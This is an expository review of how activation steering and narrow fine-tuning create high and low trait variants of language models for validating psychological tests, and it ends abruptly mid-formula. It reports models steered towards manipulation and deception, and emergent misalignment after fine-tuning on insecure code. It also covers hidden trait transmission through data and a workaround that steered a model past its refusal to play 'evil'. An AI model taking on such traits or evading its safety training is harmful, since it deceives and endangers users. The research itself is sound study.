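# Steered and fine-tuned language models as known groups for validating trait tests

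## Known-groups validation and the missing healthy group

Known-groups validation checks a psychological test by giving it to two groups of people who differ, according to independent evidence, in the attribute the test should measure. The test passes this check, which is one of several, if the groups' scores differ in the expected direction. Otherwise, the result is evidence against the test's validity.

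Researchers now want trait tests for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a model might talk up its own abilities (self-promotion) or respond as though users owed it deference or special treatment (entitlement). A trait is a disposition that shows across many situations, so a single boastful answer does not establish one, and calling it a trait does not imply that the model has feelings. An instrument is any procedure that gives a model a trait score. Validating an instrument by known groups requires some models known to be high in the trait and others known to be low. Researchers have neither, so they make them by altering copies of a model to show more or less of the trait.

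### A narcissism scale in a Geneva clinic

Known-groups validation in humans shows what a version with manufactured groups has to replace. In *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview*, Baggio, Iglesias and colleagues (2022) gave 123 psychiatric outpatients in Geneva a 13-item version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a self-report scale. The 40-item original covers seven components, including entitlement. *When does narcissism matter?*, a study of college physical education, reproduces one of the original's items, in which respondents choose between "I see myself as a good leader" and "I am not sure if I would make a good leader".

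Two clinicians who did not know the questionnaire scores interviewed the patients for narcissistic personality disorder, a diagnosis that requires at least five of nine criteria. The 11 patients who qualified for the diagnosis averaged 8.0 out of 13 on the inventory, and the 112 who did not averaged 3.1.

That result is informative only because the clinicians assigned patients to groups by interview rather than by inventory score. Had they used the scores, a gap between the groups would have been certain in advance. Psychologists call a group whose standing they take as known in this way a criterion group. Criterion groups can be more or less independent of the test. The Geneva clinicians were blind to the scores, but a diagnostic interview also relies on what patients say about themselves, so a patient's lack of self-knowledge could distort the results of both the interview and the inventory.

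The groups also differed in other ways. A larger share of the narcissistic patients were men, and five of the eleven had bipolar disorder, compared with 12 of the 112 others, so a scale that responded to elevated mood might also have separated the groups. Most of the comparison patients had borderline personality disorder, and most had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The design did not need a healthy group because it required only an independent reason to expect more narcissism in one group than in the other. Estimating a normal level of narcissism would have required a different sample.

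The gap is about two standard deviations, but the correlation between diagnosis and inventory score was only .498. Baggio and colleagues had set .7 as the minimum for two measures of the same thing, and they advise caution in using such scales to screen for the disorder. The correlation fell short partly because the high group was so small. With two groups of equal size, the same gap would give a correlation of about .71.

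### Construct validity and causes

In an early example of known-groups validation, the psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing the scores of church members with those of people who did not attend. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used the case to show that attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, since some people go to please a spouse and some believers stay at home. Finding no difference between the groups would have counted heavily against the scale, but a perfect match would also have been suspicious, because it would have suggested that the scale measured attendance instead of attitude.

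Cronbach and Meehl called the wider problem construct validity. A construct is "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or intelligence. Nobody can observe it directly, and no single outside standard establishes how much of it a person has. A proposed standard may be no better than the test, as when Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. In their account, a researcher supports a test by checking many predictions about how its scores should relate to other things, including predicted differences between groups.

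*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much shorter definition with only two conditions. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations with other tests may be useful evidence of validity, but they are not part of the definition.

The example of shoe size as a test of children's vocabulary shows why the causal clause matters. Shoe size would pass a known-groups check because it separates twelve-year-olds from six-year-olds, who differ in vocabulary. But it is worthless as a vocabulary test, because shoe size and vocabulary both grow with age and neither affects the other. An intervention would expose the problem, because teaching some of the six-year-olds a few hundred words would not change their shoe size.

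Deliberate manipulation is attractive because, on the causal account, changing the attribute should change the score, and an experimenter who can change the attribute can check whether the score changes too. Cronbach and Meehl had already listed this method for cases where differences between people are hard to assess except with the test itself. Its use with people is limited, since no clinic can temporarily raise a patient's narcissism and leave everything else unchanged. A language model looks far better suited. A researcher can copy it exactly, alter one copy, and put identical questions to both, with no differences in age, sex or medical history.

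Whether a difference in scores supports the test depends on what the alteration changed. If it changed only the trait, the difference must come from the trait. But an alteration can also affect scores without going through the trait, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching for school tests, which they take from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. A rise in scores after coaching is evidence for the test if coaching improved the pupil's thinking in school, but evidence against it if coaching improved only test-taking. A difference between groups does not identify the processes through which the trait affects the score, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that validation should examine those processes.

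### What researchers alter, and what they score

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are numbers used in that arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the temporary numbers the arithmetic produces for the text at hand, and they change with every word.

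Researchers can intervene on a model's weights, its activations or its input text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs. Prompting changes only the text, by placing an instruction before the conversation, such as to answer as a boastful assistant would. Each method produces a manufactured variant of the model. A high variant is meant to have more of the trait than the unmodified model, and a low variant less.

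Much of the testing borrows from psychology. In an agree-disagree questionnaire, the model rates each statement, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and its score is the average rating. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, gave nine models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of this kind that covers narcissism. They also had models write free answers about short everyday scenes, and used two of the nine, GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, as LLM judges to rate the personality shown in the answers. The two judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of .86, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is reassuring about consistency, but two judges can agree because the same wording influences both.

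Models' questionnaire answers often disagree with their free answers. One model in that study, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the questionnaire and 5 on the scenes. The models of 2024 are now outdated, but the mismatch persists in newer ones. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and then set them practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users. Questionnaire scores did not match behaviour on the tasks, and for sexism and racism the correlations were in the wrong direction. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, cite another study in which the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text answers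 was about 0.04, close to zero. A test of entitlement therefore needs to be validated on language models, however well it works with people.

### Why no ready-made groups exist

The Geneva clinic's comparison cannot be repeated with entitled and non-entitled models, because there is no equivalent of the blind clinical interview to diagnose self-promotion and entitlement in a model. An interview with a model is another conversation that somebody must score, and the scoring is what needs validation.

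Sorting models by maker does not help either. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* and found that two Claude models were nearly indistinguishable, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were well apart. It is also unclear what would count as a sample of models, so Jung and colleagues left out some standard statistics that assume a properly drawn sample of individuals.

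Models also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to health. Developers train them on overlapping text and then shape their behaviour with similar methods. In the study by Shao and colleagues, most models' answers showed high concern for others and low dominance. The researchers attributed this pattern to alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive, but they did not test that explanation directly. The models still differed, and Kimi K2 stood out for dominance. If shared training has given all current models the same slant, the average model has it too and cannot serve as the standard of health. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the trait or may have learned in training to give modest answers when a question is plainly about modesty. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) offers some support for the second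 explanation. It reports that established questionnaires contain explicit cues to what they measure, and that models can recognise the target and answer in socially desirable ways. Researchers also cannot assume that the unmodified model is healthy, since it may already promote itself.

Human norms look like a way out, because psychologists have given narcissism scales to a great many people. The trouble is that a norm carries over only if the scale works the same way in both populations. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets out how to check it. In the usual statistical model, the answer to an item is

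answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

The loading describes how strongly the trait moves the answer, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Strong invariance requires both to match across the two groups. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the loadings to match. If the loadings match but models agree half a point more than people do at any given level of the trait, every model will look half a point more narcissistic than a person with the same amount of the trait. This is a practical concern because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a bias towards agreement of up to 1.5 scale points. If the loadings differ as well, even differences between models can no longer be interpreted as they would be between people.

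*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that something like this happens. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models a set of 45 human questionnaires on subjects from personality to emotion regulation and well-being. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores. It partly tracked how readily a model endorses statements about having an inner life, and partly how socially desirable the statements are. Two models can therefore differ on a human scale because one more readily claims feelings and sensations, whatever the scale is called. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that validating a questionnaire in humans does not by itself establish what its scores measure in a model.

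None of this proves that models lack traits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a bad fit between human scales and model answers may reflect the wrong method, because one group of researchers who derived values from free text instead of fixed answers largely recovered the structure that theory predicts. Still, the first condition of the causal account is that the attribute exists, and this is seldom as open a question for people as it is for models. Models also still have no healthy group to supply a norm, so if a model scored 8 out of 13 on the narcissism inventory, matching the diagnosed patients in Geneva, nobody could say what the match meant.

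Manufactured variants avoid part of this problem. Researchers can push one copy of a model up on a trait and another down, which gives them an ordering without having to define a healthy model. But the labels "high" and "low" describe what the researchers tried to do to the model, while the Geneva labels described what clinicians found in the patients. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy on boastful text and another on modest text, and they then score 4.2 and 1.8 out of 5 on an entitlement questionnaire. The training may have made the first copy more entitled. It may also have made it more likely to agree with any statement, or to favor phrases that happen to occur in the questionnaire. The difference in scores could therefore mean that the questionnaire measures entitlement, or only that it detects some other effect of the training.

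## Making high and low groups by activation steering

With activation steering, a researcher can make high, low and intermediate variants of one model by changing one number, the coefficient on the direction added to the model's activations. What that direction contains determines how much else changes along with the trait.

### From a description to a direction

The usual method produces a persona vector, a steering direction for one trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Lambert sets out the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape chatbots after their initial training.

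The researcher starts with the name of a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". For entitlement, the description might mention expecting deference and special treatment from users. A strong language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), with one prompt meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The model to be steered then answers the same questions under both prompts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which produced 100 trait-showing responses and 100 contrasting ones for each trait.

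While the model writes a response, the researcher records its activations at one layer. These form a list of several thousand numbers for each piece of text. Averaging the lists over a whole response gives one list per response, and averaging again over each set gives two. The persona vector is the difference between them:

v = mean activation of trait-showing responses − mean activation of trait-suppressing responses.

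To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the chosen layer each time the model produces a piece of text:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the activation before steering, h′ is the activation after steering, and α is the steering coefficient. Suppose an activation had only two entries. If the entitled responses averaged (3, 1) and the deferential ones (1, 2), the persona vector would be (2, −1). An activation of (2, 2) would become (4, 1) at α = 1 and (0, 3) at α = −1.

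No theory determines which layer to steer, so researchers try several and keep the one with the strongest effect. The best layer varies from model to model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) most often found it at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, using an LLM judge's scores of the steered text to measure the effect. A trait score has therefore shaped the steered variant before validation begins, and if that score comes from the test being validated, the validation is partly circular.

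The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If the prompts for entitlement also make the responses longer, ruder and more theatrical, the persona vector for entitlement also partly represents length, rudeness and theatricality. Both sets also come from a model following instructions to behave in a certain way, so the vector may capture how the model plays an entitled character, which could differ from how it would behave if it were entitled by default.

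Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used a ready-made dataset with 5,000 examples labelled high and 5,000 labelled low for each trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, wanted graded scores rather than two extremes, so they had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model descriptions of the characters, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. Because each direction is fitted to questionnaire scores, using it later to test a similar questionnaire is a problem.

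### High, middle and low variants

The model is unmodified when α is zero. A positive α should give a high variant and a negative α a low one. Lambert illustrates how the effect grows with α, using a vector for "evil". At 0.5 the model gives slightly less ethical advice, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

Within a moderate range, trait scores can track the steering coefficient closely. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They made two vectors for each trait, one for the high end and one for the low end. For nine of the ten vectors, the measured personality score changed almost linearly with the coefficient (R² above 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit).

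Bhandari and colleagues made high, unmodified and low variants of five models for each Big Five trait, and scored them from 1 to 5 with an interview-style questionnaire and a GPT judge. Some of their results show what can go wrong.

| Model and trait | High variant | Unmodified | Low variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, extraversion | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, agreeableness | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
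| Ministral-8B, neuroticism | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-14B, agreeableness | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Llama's extraversion results suit test validation well because the unmodified model falls between two well-separated variants. In the other rows, the unmodified model starts near one end of the scale. Llama was already so agreeable that almost all the separation came from making it less agreeable. Ministral's neuroticism was already at the floor, so its low variant scored the same as the unmodified model. Qwen's supposedly high variant was slightly less agreeable than the unmodified model. Entitlement could easily behave like Ministral's neuroticism. If a chatbot's measured entitlement starts near the bottom, steering can produce a high group, but the low group will be effectively the same as the unmodified model.

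The variants also differed in fluency. Bhandari and colleagues looked for the largest coefficient that kept average fluency at or above 3.5 out of 5, though a few reported variants fall just below that. For conscientiousness in Llama, the high variant scored 4.8 for fluency and the low variant 3.4, so a test that measured only fluency would have separated them. Steering affected knowledge and reasoning less. At α = 4, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, stayed between 67.1 and 69.7 per cent, against 69.3 per cent unsteered. On ARC-Challenge, a test of harder reasoning questions, some variants lost six points.

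Evidence conflicts on whether steering one trait leaves the others unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for different traits were nearly at right angles, which suggests that steering one trait should hardly change the rest. Bhandari and colleagues found that three dimensions captured 96 per cent of the variation among the five trait directions in Llama. Three dimensions would capture at most 75 per cent for five unrelated directions of equal length (own calculation), so theirs overlapped considerably. The two studies used different models and built their directions differently, and neither result necessarily holds for a new trait such as entitlement.

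### How far the coefficient can go

A larger coefficient does not reliably give a more extreme variant. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including the Big Five, narcissism, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. Scores for the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Personality traits and undesirable behaviours such as manipulation peaked lower and faded earlier than simple personas and quirks of style.

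On average, steering greatly reduced coherence and relevance. Across all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers prompted a model to behave a certain way, while relevance was 44.0 under steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. For undesirable behaviours, steering produced about the same trait score as prompting the same model, 71.3 compared with 69.4. A judge can therefore give a variant a respectable trait score even when much of its text drifts off the question. Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may have favoured caricatures over subtle expressions of a trait. The steering figures come from one small model steered at one layer, and a better choice of layer might have done less harm.

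Researchers apparently cannot tell from the vector itself whether steering will work. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (r = −0.045). More examples did help for a vegan persona, where vectors built from larger sets could be used with larger coefficients before the text became incoherent. Bas and Novak also cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector pushed the model in the opposite direction to the one intended.

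The near-straight lines that Feng and colleagues found are compatible with this rise and fall if their coefficients stayed on the rising part of the curve. Researchers have to find the width of that part by trial for each model and vector, because a coefficient's effect depends on the vector's length and on how many layers receive it. Bhandari and colleagues used coefficients from 4 to 12 on vectors scaled to length one. Zeng and colleagues used 0 to 2.5, and Frising and Balcells got gibberish beyond 0.4 in either direction.

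Even within that narrow range, Frising and Balcells had mixed success. They gave the steered Llama 3.3 70B five extraverted and five introverted statements, half of the ten taken from the questionnaire used to build the vector, and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. With their most reliable vector, the choices shifted steadily, though in jumps, from introverted to extraverted as α rose. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect. Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, such as those about a difficult decision or a dissatisfied customer.

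Frising and Balcells inspected the open-ended answers by eye, so they may have missed small changes. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use steered models as a criterion group. A trait is supposed to show across many situations, so a model that endorses extraverted statements but talks to customers exactly as before is a poor example of a high group. If a questionnaire separates that model from the low group, this is weak evidence that the questionnaire measures the trait.

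### Traits that steering does not move

Zeng and colleagues tested whether steering could change 53 traits, from a therapist's empathy to sarcasm, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. It was intractable if it started below 70 and barely changed, or if the researchers could not make a usable steering vector.

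Summed across the different kinds of trait, the counts for Qwen3-8B are 28 steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. For gpt-oss-20b they are 18 steerable, 29 natural and six intractable, so a trait that steers well in one model may not in another. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering produced the biggest gains for exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

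The list did not include entitlement or self-promotion, so the results do not show how those traits respond to steering. Researchers should be careful with self-promotion because hyperbole was easy to steer and boasting usually involves exaggeration. A vector for self-promotion could work mostly by making the model exaggerate about everything. The study also used only positive coefficients, so its labels describe how well steering can increase a trait. A trait labeled natural might still allow a good low variant.

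For evil, one of the intractable traits, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the trait-showing responses when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector from a publicly available copy of the model that had been fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and added it to the original. The original's evil score reached about 62 out of 100, but scores varied very widely between responses. Sometimes the model began to reason towards a harmful answer and then refused. Safety training can therefore block this method for the unpleasant traits that researchers want to study, and the workaround relies on a second model whose training may have changed much else.

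### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A persona vector combines its components into a single direction. A sparse autoencoder can separate them. It is an additional network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has its own direction and often a label that a language model generated from the texts in which the feature was active.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, in a small DeepSeek model. They began in the same way, with the mean activations for prompts that called for a trait and prompts that called for its opposite. They then used the autoencoder to express the contrast as features, ranked the features by how much they differed, and added only the top few:

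h′ = h + δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + …

Each u is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and each δ sets how strongly to add it. δ is positive for features typical of the trait and negative for features typical of its opposite. A search over the number and strength of features selected nine positive and four negative features for extraversion, and 25 positive features for openness.

Steering with individual features helps validation because researchers can see what they are changing. If features for self-praise and exclamation marks both rank highly, researchers can leave out the one for exclamation marks, which they can't do with an undivided persona vector. But the feature labels are guesses, and the features researchers leave out may be part of the trait.

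Steering strength still has limits. For all five traits, Courtis and Hu's combined score for trait expression and general ability rose with steering strength and then dropped, usually because the text was losing coherence. Steering also didn't reliably move text in the intended direction. When Courtis and Hu measured how closely the steered text resembled reference texts high in each trait, the text steered down on openness came closer than the text steered up, though they point out that this measure can confuse discussing openness with showing it. Human raters confidently picked out the steered text in 98 per cent of cases for conscientiousness but in only 30 per cent for openness.

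### A Dark Triad experiment with two kinds of features

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) is the study closest to a known-groups test of narcissism. They steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with sparse-autoencoder features linked to the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and compared two ways of choosing the features.

Berg and Lulla used the contrastive method to look for features that behaved differently in dark and kind responses. They took 140 items from four established questionnaires, including the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, and had the model respond to each in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative, entitled person and once as a kind, ethical one. Plain answers of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" had given no useful contrast. They kept the three features that stood out most in the dark responses, labeled "manipulation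 and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". When they repeated the search with 15 scenarios of their own, "manipulation and control" again ranked first, but only two of the top five dark features were the same as before.

The other method was to search the labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". The search returned three entirely different features, labelled "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

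Berg and Lulla then used five instruments:

- the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements for each of the three traits
- a 36-item empathy questionnaire, which includes a callousness scale
- a behavioural task of their own, with 12 short scenes about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity
- 20 moral dilemmas, half of which offer little benefit in return for doing harm and half a large one
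- a six-item game in which the model, knowing the payoffs, advises a trusting partner which option to take

Each condition had five runs. Scores in the table range from 1 to 5, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm, first for a small benefit and then for a large one.

| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Behavioural task | Callousness | Harm endorsed (%) |
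|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.56 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 20 / 20 |
| Contrastive features, +0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 2.53 | 18 / 40 |
| Contrastive features, +0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 3.73 | 48 / 50 |
| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 40 / 36 |
| Label-searched features, +0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 46 / 56 |
| Told to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 40 / 50 |

Whether the behavioural task passed validation depended on how the researcher chose the three features to steer. The label-searched features raised the Short Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but barely changed the behavioural task score (1.33 compared with 1.38). The contrastive features raised both. A researcher using only the label-searched features to make a high group would have concluded that the questionnaire was valid and the behavioural task was not, whereas both would have passed with the contrastive features.

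Berg and Lulla conclude that label-searched features change what the model reports about itself without changing what it does. Their figures support this only in part. The label-searched features raised endorsement of harm in the dilemmas about as much as the contrastive ones did, and answering a dilemma is not self-description. The behavioural task also did not observe the model's actions. The model rated each scene with a single digit, under a system prompt telling it that it was taking a personality questionnaire.

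The comparison was also uneven, because Berg and Lulla tuned the steering only for the contrastive features. They tried several combinations of feature number and steering strength on the Short Dark Triad and the behavioural task, the same two instruments whose results they later reported. They chose three features at 0.4, which had raised both scores by 0.75. Because they chose the setting for its effect on these scores, the increases are not independent evidence that the instruments work. The label-searched features were steered at the same strength, and might have moved the behavioural task at a different one. The search also showed that the dose can be too high. With five features at 0.4, the behavioural task score reached 4.00, but the model gave usable answers to only three of the 12 items, and incoherence of this kind can itself produce high scores.

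In the behavioural task, steering the contrastive features most clearly affected selfish and self-promoting choices. The ratings for claiming credit for a team's work and for reporting a colleague's mistake to get ahead both rose from 2 to 4. The two deception items stayed at 1. Steering the three features one at a time raised the total by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32. These rises add up to 0.85, which is more than the 0.77 rise from steering all three together, although Berg and Lulla describe the joint rise as more than the sum of the separate ones.

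Berg and Lulla claim that steering did not affect deception, because answers in the advice game were identical in every condition. They suggest that safety training may have protected the model against lying in particular. But the game may be a poor test of deception. Even the model told to be a Machiavellian manipulator gave the same answers as the unsteered one. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between the two options, the answer still did not change, although both an honest adviser and a dishonest one would have had reason to switch. Answers that do not depend on the payoffs provide little evidence about whether a model lies about them.

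### A low variant that scored highest on narcissism

For narcissism, the important comparison is between the variants steered up and down with the contrastive features. Berg and Lulla do not report every subscale mean, but most of what is missing follows from the figures they do give. The total on the Short Dark Triad is the average of the three subscales. The unsteered model had a total of 2.56, with 3.00 for Machiavellianism and 1.65 for psychopathy, so its narcissism score was

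3 × 2.56 − 3.00 − 1.65 = 3.03.

Steering up added 0.36, which gives 3.39. For the model steered down, the paper reports 3.47 directly, and the same arithmetic on its other scores gives 3.46.

| Subscale | Steered down (−0.4) | Unsteered | Steered up (+0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.64 | 3.00 | 3.56 (arithmetic) |
| Narcissism | 3.47 | about 3.03 (arithmetic) | about 3.39 (arithmetic) |
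| Psychopathy | 1.43 | 1.65 | 3.00 |

The variant intended to score low scored highest on narcissism. It scored only 0.08 above the high variant, a difference too small to confirm with five runs, but its increase over the unsteered model was much larger and statistically significant (p = 0.016). Scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved in the intended directions.

One likely reason is that the features were not specific to narcissism. The dark persona behind them combined manipulation, entitlement, exploitation and deceit, and none of the three labels includes grandiosity or self-importance. Steering up raised psychopathy by 1.35 points and narcissism by only 0.36. Subtracting the same features may have removed manipulation and recklessness and left a model more willing to agree with confident statements about itself, though Berg and Lulla did not test this. Alternatively, the subscale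 may not measure narcissism in this model, in which case its rise is not evidence of how narcissistic the variant was. To choose between these explanations, a known-groups study would need other evidence of the variant's narcissism. The total score hides the subscale's rise, because it fell from 2.56 to 2.51, as expected for a low variant.

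## Making high and low groups by narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on a small dataset about one behaviour or trait. The resulting variant needs no steering vector or special prompt, but researchers give up some control over what the model learns. A model trained on boastful answers might learn to boast, to exaggerate or to behave badly in general, because all of these would fit the examples.

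### Training a trait in

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher pairs each prompt with a response that shows the trait. For entitlement, the prompt might be a user's correction and the response a demand for an apology. Training then adjusts the weights to make such responses more probable. For a prompt x and a response made of the pieces of text y₁, y₂ and so on, it reduces

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

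The loss is small when the model would have written nearly the same response itself. It is usually summed over only the response, so the model learns to give such answers but does not learn to write such questions.

Preference training uses two responses to each prompt, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Swapping the two responses gives a low variant. With supervised training, the low variant needs a second dataset with the same prompts and opposite answers.

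Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to them:

W′ = W + sBA.

W is a block of original weights with d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and s is a fixed scale. With d = 4,000 and r = 8, W has 16 million numbers and the adapter only 64,000 (own calculation). The adapter resembles a steering vector in that it can shift the block's output in at most r independent directions, but those directions are learned in training, and the size of the shift depends on the input text.

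The strength of the trait depends on how long training lasts. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) controlled it by varying the number of training steps when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to express emotions such as anger and joy. After 2,048 steps of supervised training, GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion in 73.5 per cent of the model's open-ended answers. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one only 46.7 per cent of the time, whereas prompted models did so every time. Emotions are passing states rather than traits, but the mismatch matters for validation. The open-ended test would have looked much better than the multiple-choice one if the high group were these fine-tuned variants, but worse if it were prompted variants.

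Steering produces a series of variants from one direction, whereas fine-tuning produces one model for each combination of original model, dataset, training method and settings. Researchers can save copies at several points during training to get weaker and stronger variants, but a variant low in the trait requires a new training run. The change persists in every later conversation unless someone detaches the adapter, and it can affect behavior well beyond the subject of the training data.

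### How narrow training spreads

The best-known case of this spread is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge rated 20 per cent of the answers as misaligned, for instance because they recommended crimes or the enslavement of humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

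Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent behind the examples as well as their content.

The size of the effect depends on the questions and the answer format. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original rate of 20 per cent came from eight selected questions and that a set of 48 gave 6 per cent. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked the models to answer in Python code or JSON (a data format), both of which resemble the training data. A test in the same format as the training data may therefore separate the groups more easily than one in a different format, even if both measure the trait equally well.

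Fine-tuning on ordinary text can also change a model's behaviour beyond the subject of the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent while its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that even training on number sequences written by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, although the researchers had discarded every sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666. If one model writes the boastful examples used to train another, those examples may therefore pass on traits that reading them would not reveal.

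One explanation is that models already represent a general kind of bad character, and narrow training strengthens that representation. Betley and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. To test the idea in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the unmodified model read identical text with the speaker described as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport.

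Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. This is good evidence that a general persona can cause the spread. However, removing the directions also abolished the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so some of the fall may only reflect the model's failure to learn that behaviour.

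Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The original model therefore partly determines which answers become misaligned.

Different datasets also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

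shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

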